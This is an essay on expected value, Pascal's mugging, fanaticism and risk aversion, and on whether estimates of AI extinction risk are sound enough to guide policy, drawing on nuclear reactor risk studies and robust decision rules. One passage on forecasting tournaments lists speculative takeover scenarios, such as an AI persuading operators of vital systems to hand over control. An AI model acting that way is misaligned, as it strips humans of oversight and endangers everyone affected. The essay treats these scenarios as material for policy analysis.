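If an insurer covers a million houses and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, about 1,000 will burn. The insurer can charge slightly more than the average loss and be almost sure of a profit. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes the general argument. If you face the same gamble enough times, with independent results, your average result will almost certainly be close to the gamble's expected value. Choosing the option with the highest expected value is therefore a good policy in the long run.

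A single loss can end a series of bets, leaving no long run over which to average. Suppose a bet triples your money nine times in ten and otherwise takes all of it. If you stake everything on it fifty times in a row, your money is multiplied by more than 10²¹ on average, but you have a 99.5% chance of ending with nothing. Extinction would end humanity's series in the same way, so accepting every gamble with a good average could leave almost no chance that anyone survives.

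The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that even an ordinary person lives only once, and too briefly for long odds to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people's choices, and long shots will pay off if enough people take them. This reply works well for donors who fund separate medical projects, because one project can fail while another succeeds, but poorly for extinction, which would end everyone's series of gambles at once. Wilkinson does think the universe may contain infinitely many people making decisions, but their successes would do little for people on Earth.

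### What the axioms allow you to multiply

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason that applies even to a gamble you face only once. They set out conditions, or axioms, for a person's preferences among gambles with known probabilities. In plain words:

- You can compare any two gambles. You prefer one of them, or you are indifferent.
- If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. This is transitivity.
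- If you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B. This is continuity.
- If you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is, and the same holds for other odds. This is independence.

They proved that if your preferences meet all these conditions, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that you always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility. Someone who says that no amount of wealth justifies even a tiny chance of extinction rejects continuity, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

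The theorem justifies multiplying probabilities by utilities, but not by dollars or lives. Suppose an official would accept up to 200 million certain deaths to remove a 1% chance of extinction. That official treats extinction as 100 times as bad as 200 million deaths, although it would kill only 40 times as many people. Another official might accept no more than 10 million deaths. Both can satisfy every axiom, and neither has to set the limit at the expected death toll of 80 million, which is 1% of 8 billion. Requiring that limit takes a separate moral premise, that a disaster twice as deadly is exactly twice as bad.

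### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probability by magnitude can lead to absurd decisions when the stakes have no limit. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue whose victim is the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who had argued that a chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

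In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep a promise. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

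A natural reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times. If belief always fell at least as fast as the prize grew, no promise would be big enough. Yudkowsky doubted that it would fall that fast. On a standard formal theory, hypotheses with shorter descriptions are more probable, and a few symbols can describe an unimaginably large number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He was worried about AI in particular, because a machine built to follow the calculation would pay the mugger, whom a person can simply dismiss. The chance that some other stranger might punish you for paying doesn't help much, because unless the two possibilities cancelled exactly, the tiny difference between them would decide the matter.

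Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is preparing a plague, and that buying the stranger a pint will keep a vaccine laboratory open. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance, and the rest of the story one in a million. Multiplying these by the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate makes the pint worth ten lives. Pascal then remembers that humanity will probably die out early anyway. This cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (Balfour's mugger says 200, an arithmetic slip), which is still excellent value for £2.

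The mugger adds that Pascal will face the same problem in everyday decisions. Driving to one shop rather than another might slightly raise the chance of a crash with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If 10¹⁶ lives count in full, Pascal could end up choosing where to buy groceries on the basis of such far-fetched scenarios. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates, much as the donor in search of the best project should. To do this, Pascal would need to know how large his mistakes are likely to be.

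### Fanaticism or something worse

The mugger is easy to dismiss, but it is hard to find a general rule for doing so that doesn't lead to other absurd results. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why with another story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are dying, and you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and your chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

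If you think all the trades are good, you must accept the last ticket in place of the first. This is fanaticism, the view that a large enough prize or loss, however improbable, outweighs any certain outcome. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness. To avoid it, you have to refuse at least one trade, even though the extra risk is tiny and the prize could be as large as you like. The only alternative is to give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

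Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. He admits that his own intuition favours the bed nets, but argues that a theory that agrees with this intuition has worse implications than fanaticism does.

If we avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on how good the world can be, the value of a choice can depend on events that have nothing to do with it. If wonderful civilizations flourished long ago in distant galaxies, the world may already be near the ceiling, and then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find this very hard to believe, since those galaxies have no effect on the people in poverty.

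In Wilkinson's strangest case, you would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. You are also unsure how much happiness and misery there was in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. If you are unsure enough, the long shot gives the world as a whole at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of value as the safe option does. It is hard to deny that such an option is better, so you should take the long shot. Yet you know that if archaeologists discovered exactly what happened, you would switch back to the safe option whatever they found.

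On the type of curve Wilkinson uses, the uncertainty in this example must be about a billion lives wide, and the tails must be so fat that the curve has no average. Nobody is that unsure about the Indus Valley, though people might be that unsure about the whole universe.

Fanatics also end up with preferences they know they will reverse. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on without end. Its average payout is infinite, but any actual payout is finite. If you hold one of these tickets, you know you will want to swap whatever it pays for a fresh ticket, even though the two tickets are equally good beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory leads to a similar conflict unless it gives up the even more basic principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out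 at least as well whatever happens.

Beckstead and Thomas also describe a future society that is almost sure nobody can create infinite value. If its members are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on looking for a way to create it instead of building an excellent finite world, and may never stop. Beckstead and Thomas find every option unpalatable and leave the problem as a paradox. That seems right, and it means that nobody can dismiss an argument about AI just by pointing out that expected value sometimes leads to strange conclusions, because its rivals do too.

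### What the escapes cost

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith have recently defended versions of this idea. Smith argues that nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, so any workable rule must allow a margin of error, and if we may ignore events with no chance of happening, we may also ignore those with almost none. Wilkinson answers that the new cut-off would need a margin too, as would each one after it, until we could ignore everything. Smith's preferred version avoids a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't rule out fanaticism when a gamble has a limited number of outcomes.

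Another problem with a fixed cut-off is that we can divide any event into less probable ones. Someone could split a 1% chance of AI catastrophe into scenarios so detailed that each falls below the cut-off, and then ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by grouping outcomes, so that we would set aside the very best and very worst results only if the total chance of anything that extreme fell below the cut-off.

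The repair doesn't solve the other problem, which is that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives, if it fell just below the cut-off, would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one. Our wish to ignore small chances also isn't a reliable guide to where the cut-off belongs. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

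Another response is to bound utility, which lets the probabilities count in full but limits how good or bad an outcome can be. Such a limit is easy to accept for wealth. For Jones's planner with a γ of 2, for example, no amount of consumption can raise satisfaction above 7. A limit is harder to accept for lives, because it implies that saving a person matters less if many others are already doing well.

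Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which 10 billion years of happy life is already close to the limit:

| Coin toss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

A person with this limit could prefer A, and give up an even chance of a vastly longer life to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery. A limit on how bad things can be is even harder to defend, because the millionth year of suffering doesn't seem less bad than the first. So anyone who fears that AI could cause immense suffering can't easily use bounded utility to stop small chances of enormous losses from dominating the calculation.

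Accepting one of these responses may not be enough to avoid the problem. Suppose you are 99% sure that value has a limit but give a 1% chance to a moral theory on which it doesn't. If you also use expected utility to weigh moral theories, the theory without a limit will determine your choice once the stakes are large enough. Beckstead and Thomas note that you could instead follow whichever theory you find most likely, but you would then ignore all the others, even those you find almost as likely.

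### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Many people would rather save 40 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 100 or none, although the gamble saves 50 on average. Expected utility theory can explain this only by counting the hundredth life saved for less than the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that people can value every life equally and still care about risk, and her theory measures the two separately. For a gamble that gives the better of two outcomes with probability p, its value is

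u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

You start from the worse outcome and add a share of the possible improvement. In expected utility theory that share is p. For someone who dislikes risk it is smaller, for example p². The gamble is then worth 0.5² × 100, or 25 lives, so this person chooses the 40. Buchak has to give up the independence axiom, because the weight of an outcome depends on the other possible outcomes.

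The theory doesn't stop the mugger. A one-in-a-million chance now counts as one in a trillion, but he can make up for that by promising a million times as much. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, the risk-weighted value of a long shot can still grow without limit unless utility is bounded.

Aversion to risk at first seems to favour more caution about extinction. If survival is worth 100 and extinction 0, a 99% chance of survival is worth 99 by the ordinary calculation, but only 98.01 if we represent risk aversion by squaring the probability of survival, r(p) = p². Removing the 1% risk is therefore worth 1.99 instead of 1, almost twice as much.

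The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that the opposite can be true, because extinction may not be the worst outcome. A long future full of misery would be worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that survival leads to a happy future worth 100 with a probability of 70% and to a miserable one worth −100 with a probability of 30%. The ordinary average is 40, well above the 0 for extinction. The risk-weighted value is

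−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2

so a risk-averse person who counts future lives in this way would think extinction slightly better. With these outcomes, the chance of a happy future would have to exceed 71% to make survival worth preserving, compared with 50% on the ordinary calculation. Thorstad lists this kind of argument among the ways to resist the case for reducing existential risk. Few people will accept its conclusion, and many will take it as a reason to reject one of the premises, such as the idea that we can add up distant happiness and misery and set the total against the lives of everyone now on Earth. But it does show that "play it safe" is not clear advice until we know which outcome is the worst.

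The effect of risk aversion also depends on whether people apply it to the difference they personally make or to how the world as a whole turns out. If a donor's gift would lower a 1% chance of extinction by one in a million, its ordinary expected value is 8,000 of today's 8 billion lives. A donor who applies the risk weighting r(p) = p² to their personal difference would value the gift at only 0.008 lives, far less than saving one person from malaria. A donor who applies the same weighting to how the world turns out would value it at about 16,000 lives, two million times as much.

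### Is AI risk a Pascal case?

People who work on AI safety often object to the comparison with Pascal's wager. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that some of them, when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%. None gave a minute probability and then appealed to the vast number of future people. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that even a one-in-a-million risk isn't Pascalian, because we routinely insure against risks of that size or try to prevent them.

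If the risk really is 1%, this objection succeeds. The expected loss is 80 million deaths, even without counting future people, and none of the escapes would make that loss negligible. If we set a cut-off high enough to ignore a 1% chance, we would also have to ignore many ordinary medical risks. Even if there is a limit on how bad an outcome can be, everyone dying would presumably still be very bad.

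The critics dispute the 1% itself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would justify drastic measures, perhaps including a halt to AI development. They conclude that it matters a great deal whether anyone has a sound basis for saying 1% rather than 0.01%, and they think nobody has. People who work on AI safety sincerely believe in a 10% risk, so they are not reasoning like Pascal, but their estimate could still be wrong.

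Narayanan and Kapoor reserve the comparison with Pascal for a different argument, that extinction would prevent so many future lives that avoiding it should always come first. The comparison is fair there. To tell the two arguments apart, we can leave out future people and see whether the recommendation changes. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending $400 billion doesn't depend on them, unlike an argument that relies on 10⁵² future lives to make up for a minute probability.

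Even if an AI catastrophe is likely, AI safety work could still be a Pascal case if any one person has only a tiny chance of preventing it. The forum post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* gives the example of God tossing a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay a stranger in an alley who claims to have some influence over the coin, because the payment is so unlikely to change the result. A related post, *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, also separates the chance of an outcome from the chance of changing it, but argues that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe isn't that small.

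A small donor's chance of preventing extinction is probably tiny. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A gift of $1,000 is a ten-millionth of the cost, so it has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. If donors ignored chances that small, none would give, and together they would lose a programme that prevents 8 million expected deaths. A commenter on the coin-toss post made the general point that when many people each refuse a long shot, they can turn down something that is almost certain to be worthwhile as a whole.

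This reply works only if the contributions add up. A million payments to the mugger would achieve nothing if he has no powers, because they all depend on the same false story. Gifts to AI safety could also fail together if the research they pay for turns out to be useless. The donor therefore needs an estimate of what the whole programme would do, because the size of their own chance of making a difference can't settle the matter.

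If a $10 billion programme would cut the risk of human extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points, it would save one life in expectation for every $1,250, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets save a life for about $5,000. If the programme cut the risk by only 0.01 points, its cost per life would rise to $12,500, and bed nets would be the better buy. The two cost the same per life at a cut of 0.025 points. A donor's p(doom) doesn't settle which to fund, because someone who puts it at 50% could reasonably expect a smaller cut than that, and someone who puts it at 1% could expect a larger one.

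## Are the figures sound enough to justify public policy?

An estimate good enough to guide a donor may still be too weak to justify a law, because a law also binds people who don't believe the estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no existing estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is good enough to base policy on. They don't object to scholars making such forecasts or to companies using them.

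### What would persuade a sceptic?

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to how often similar events have happened, a model the sceptic also trusts, or a good record of earlier forecasts.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have crashed. The estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which past drivers they compare, which is close enough for setting a premium. By contrast, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament of the probability of human extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range.

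A trusted model can give a probability without any past cases. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes works out that a burglar is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Because the burglar's behaviour is otherwise predictable, Holmes can calculate that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching the burglar on a particular stakeout.

Estimates of asteroid risk combine impact frequencies with a model. Kent cites an estimate of a 1 in 100 million chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in any given year. A sceptic can separately dispute the counts of small impacts, the extrapolation to large ones and the physics of how dust would darken the sky, and both sides will know what evidence would settle each dispute.

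The tournament's forecasters had to explain their answers too, but Narayanan and Kapoor found little in the explanations that a sceptic could check. One forecast scenario was that AI might persuade the operators of vital systems to hand over control. Another was that it might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and accidentally kill everyone. A more hopeful one was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

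They also reject a forecaster's record as a substitute for reasons, because skill at predicting other events may not carry over to extinction. They add that careful forecasters have to allow for the chance that their own model is wrong, which no model can calculate, so the final figure is bound to be a guess. This argument would also count against the asteroid estimate, because the chance of a mistake matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. The asteroid estimate is still much better supported than the AI figures, but the difference is one of degree.

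### Who has to prove what?

To show that a government should ignore a forecast, Narayanan and Kapoor need a moral premise as well as poor evidence. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast therefore has to explain it to the public, while someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't, because readers can ignore the odds. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a danger they may not believe in.

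Someone who fears AI can use the same principle to object to letting companies build it. If she thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing her family, a government that allows this is exposing her to danger because it believes the risk is small, and she can reasonably reject that belief.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. A free country applies that rule to publishing a book, but it requires the makers of a new medicine or a nuclear reactor to show that it is safe before they can sell or operate it. Whether AI should be treated like a book or like a reactor depends partly on how dangerous it is, so a rule about the burden of proof can't replace a judgment about the risk.

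The footnote also explains why they discuss only the biases that would make estimates too high. They suggest several:

- People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will readily believe it could do terrible harm.
- Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment to the cause.
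- Forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction.

In most subjects, evidence would eventually correct a bias that forecasters share. If election forecasters always favoured the politicians in office, a few elections would expose the bias. Forecasts of AI extinction can't be corrected this way, so forecasters may keep their initial opinions.

These are reasonable suspicions, but they apply to some estimates more than others. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else, which is hard to explain by an echo chamber. Other pressures push estimates down. Someone whose salary and shares depend on AI has a reason to think it safe, and the lack of evidence makes a bias toward low estimates as hard to correct as a bias toward high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say they find the reasons for expecting underestimates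 less persuasive, but they don't include those reasons in their essay.

### If nobody knows the risk, should governments wait?

Narayanan and Kapoor end the essay by advising governments to reject policies that seem attractive only if the danger is urgent and serious, above all restrictions on AI development. They call such policies unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and promise to defend this claim in a later essay. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

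The reader is right, because the argument counts against an estimate of 0.01% as much as against one of 10%. Anyone who recommends against restrictions needs some reason to think they would do more harm than good, which is also a forecast.

An employee of Metaculus wrote a longer defence of using probabilities in policy. She pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor are making forecasts too, only vaguer ones, when they call a risk "negligible". She also argued that how a forecast changes can be more useful than its level. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45% by 28 January and reached 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

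The invasion of Ukraine shows how forecasts can help a government, but it was easier to forecast than AI extinction. Observers could count the troops gathering at the border, and within weeks everyone knew whether the forecasts were right.

Her other example is a sceptic who puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. This error supports her case, since nobody could have found it if the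 sceptic had said only "very unlikely".

Another reader imagined that a large share of national-security experts put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in the coming year at 5%. A sensible government would not dismiss that estimate as unscientific, but it would ask the experts for their reasons. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence along with their numbers, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only researchers' combined answers.

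On Savage's theory, a government that refuses to state a probability still reveals one by what it does. Suppose the United States rejects a rule that would cost $100 billion and halve the chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so the rule's expected benefit would exceed its cost if the chance of extinction were above about 0.006%. By rejecting the rule, the government acts as if the chance were lower.

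Officials might have other reasons to reject the rule, however. If they thought it would remove only a hundredth of the risk, they could reject it at any probability of catastrophe up to 0.3%. They might also believe that they have no right to impose it, whatever the risk. A policy therefore reflects a mixture of judgments about danger, effectiveness and rights, and the weakest of these is harder to challenge if officials never state them.

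### "Three in a million"

Compton reportedly set a limit for the wartime bomb project of a 3 in a million chance of global catastrophe, which seems like the kind of explicit standard a government should have. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths.

Kent could find no calculation behind the number. He writes that the physicists instead had an analysis by Emil Konopinski and colleagues, who argued from established physical principles that a nuclear explosion could not be expected to set off an unstoppable reaction in the air, and that such a reaction in the oceans was even less likely. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that the analysis was definitive, because the conditions for a catastrophe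 could not plausibly arise.

The good reason for going ahead was an argument that other physicists could check, and Compton's figure added nothing to it. Neither those who worry about AI catastrophe nor those who doubt it have an argument as strong as Konopinski's.

### The reactor study that its own regulator disowned

The US government has also published a carefully calculated figure and then withdrawn its support. The figure was for nuclear reactors, which officials had begun to restrict long before anyone could estimate the chance of an accident. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, describes a rule from the late 1940s that set how far people had to live from a reactor:

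distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A committee proposed a rule that required five empty miles around a nuclear reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, saying that too little was known to recommend anything less. This precedent suggests that a government doesn't need a reliable probability before it can restrict something. However, the rule soon became unworkable because the required zones extended beyond even the remote Hanford site in Washington State.

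The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted probabilities that would reassure the public. In the 1950s some experts refused to provide any, because giving a number would imply that one could be calculated. In the 1960s a contractor calculated that the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. At the lower figure, a reactor could run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first catastrophe. The commission recognised that these numbers were useless and did not publish the study they were meant for.

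The US Atomic Energy Commission then hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a better estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures of individual parts. If an accident requires two pumps to fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if the same careless mechanic services both pumps, they may fail together, and the true chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

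The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) said that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured". But it gave the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant as 1 in 5 billion a year, and compared this with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning. It estimated that the accident probabilities could be off by a factor of 5, and the size of the consequences by a factor of 4, in either direction. If both could be off at once, the highest expected loss would be 400 times the lowest.

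A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found even that range too narrow. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it found their uncertainty greatly understated because of poor data, common-cause failures and questionable statistics. In a January 1979 policy statement, the NRC accepted these findings, withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable (Lewis 1979; this Lewis was a staff lawyer who sent the statement to an appeal board that March).

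The NRC kept the method but limited its use. On the day of the statement, Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told staff that the study's probabilities must not be the principal basis for any regulatory decision. Staff could still use them to compare alternative designs if they took the criticisms into account. A comparison can be accurate even when the total is badly wrong. If every probability in the study is ten times too low, a design with half the estimated risk of another still has half the risk.

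NRC staff also searched for earlier decisions that had relied on the study and found only three uses that needed reconsideration. The numbers seem to have mattered more in public argument than in licensing. In their report, the staff acknowledged that most of the NRC's letters on the subject had not properly explained the uncertainty, and asked whether officials had used the results to calm concerns that deserved an answer.

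Two months after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A small loss of cooling water caused the accident, and operators made it worse by misreading their instruments. Bartel notes that the study had identified small leaks as a serious danger when most safety work focused on large ones, although it had not predicted this exact sequence. The accident revived interest in the method. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian says analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could focus on making them safer. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) called for wider use of the method wherever the data were good enough, alongside traditional engineering rules. It responded to worries about uncertainty by noting that the method often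 exposes gaps in knowledge but doesn't create them.

This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of headline figures, but not their decision to examine only the high ones, because the figure the NRC disowned was a low one that officials had used to reassure people. The history also suggests that breaking a danger into steps is useful even if the overall figure is unreliable. Carlsmith's six steps are a little like a fault tree, but reactor engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable records for the steps to an AI catastrophe. Even a comparison between two safety measures would rest on judgment until researchers can measure how often each one fails.

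### September 2026

Most people first heard of p(doom) in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger's estimate is more than 30,000 times Compton's, which caused no controversy when a magazine printed it in 1959.

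Axios explained that a 10% p(doom) can be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas the public heard it as they would hear a one-in-ten warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety. The public did not misunderstand. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and a sincere 10% is alarming whoever states it. But the comparison fails because an aircraft engineer, unlike an AI researcher, could support the figure with test results.

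People also lose track of what a number measures as they repeat it. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. In an interview quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton gave the same range for AI taking over, which people might survive, and called the estimate a "wild guess". Hinton also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

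Hinton is more certain of a wider range, saying that pretty much all experts would put the chance of a takeover between 1% and 99%. Yann LeCun's p(doom) is effectively zero and Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.99%, both outside that range. The range would be little help to a government anyway, since 1% and 99% could call for very different policies.

Officials can also misjudge what a number implies. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited a p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism about technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would call a figure optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower. They think experts are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer plain words. They praise the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, although they disagree with it.

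Some of what researchers said that September was more useful to a legislator than a percentage. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust ways of making it do what they want. A government can ask whether developers have those methods. It is even easier to follow up on Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan, because a legislator can ask the company to produce one. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for other senators.

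### What official documents do with the number

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and its severity. That is close to Kaplan and Garrick's view, since a combination need not be a product. In practice the law avoids most of the calculation. It bans certain uses of AI, lists others as high-risk, and places extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is a crude guide to danger, but a company and a regulator can agree on it even if they disagree completely about p(doom).

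According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Researchers can test a claim about what systems can do, which makes it a better basis for regulation than a probability of extinction. But the report's finding applies only to the systems that existed at the time, and a more capable model could make it outdated within months.

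## What can be used in place of a single figure?

Lohn compares a sceptical group, which gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, with a concerned group, which gave it a 25% chance. If every such catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 8 million deaths on the first estimate and 2 billion on the second. Neither group believes the average of the two estimates. A government can instead keep both estimates and look for policies that make sense on either.

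### Policies that work across the range

Suppose a government has three options. It can carry on as now. It can require safeguards that halve the risk but delay some medical advances, at a cost of 1 million lives. Or it can halt AI development, which removes the risk but delays cures for so long that 600 million people die who would have lived. With these invented costs, the expected deaths in millions are:

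| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 25% | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 8 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Safeguards | 5 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 401 |
| Halt | 600 | 600 | 600 | 595 |

Carrying on leads to more deaths than the safeguards at every probability in the range. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, meaning one that is never better than an alternative and sometimes worse. Both groups could therefore prefer the safeguards to carrying on, even if they don't settle their disagreement. They would still disagree about the halt, which beats the safeguards only if the risk is above about 15%.

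One rule for choosing between the safeguards and the halt is maxmin expected utility. For each policy, you find the probability in the range that gives the worst expected result, then pick the policy whose worst result is best:

choose the policy a with the highest value of min E_p[u(a)]

where the minimum covers every probability p in the range. A government that follows this rule will choose the halt, because its worst case is 600 million deaths and the worst case for the safeguards is 1,001 million. The rule also fits the choices of Ellsberg's subjects. A bet on red wins 30 times in 90, but a bet on black might never win, so someone who looks at the worst case prefers red.

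Another rule, minimax regret, compares each policy with the best one available. If the risk is 0.1%, the halt has a regret of 595 million, the number of deaths it causes beyond those under the safeguards. If the risk is 25%, the safeguards have a regret of 401 million. A government following this rule chooses the safeguards because their largest regret is smaller. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets the largest regret as the most a policymaker may have to pay in compensation. Economists who study climate change use both rules, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes minimax regret as the less conservative of the two.

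*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to 100 models of the climate and the economy, built from published research. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model in the usual way, but not across the models, because experts have no strong consensus on how likely each one is to be right. It concludes that a policy meant to hold up across the models should cut emissions faster. For AI, the range of estimates comes mostly from people's opinions, so there is less to compare.

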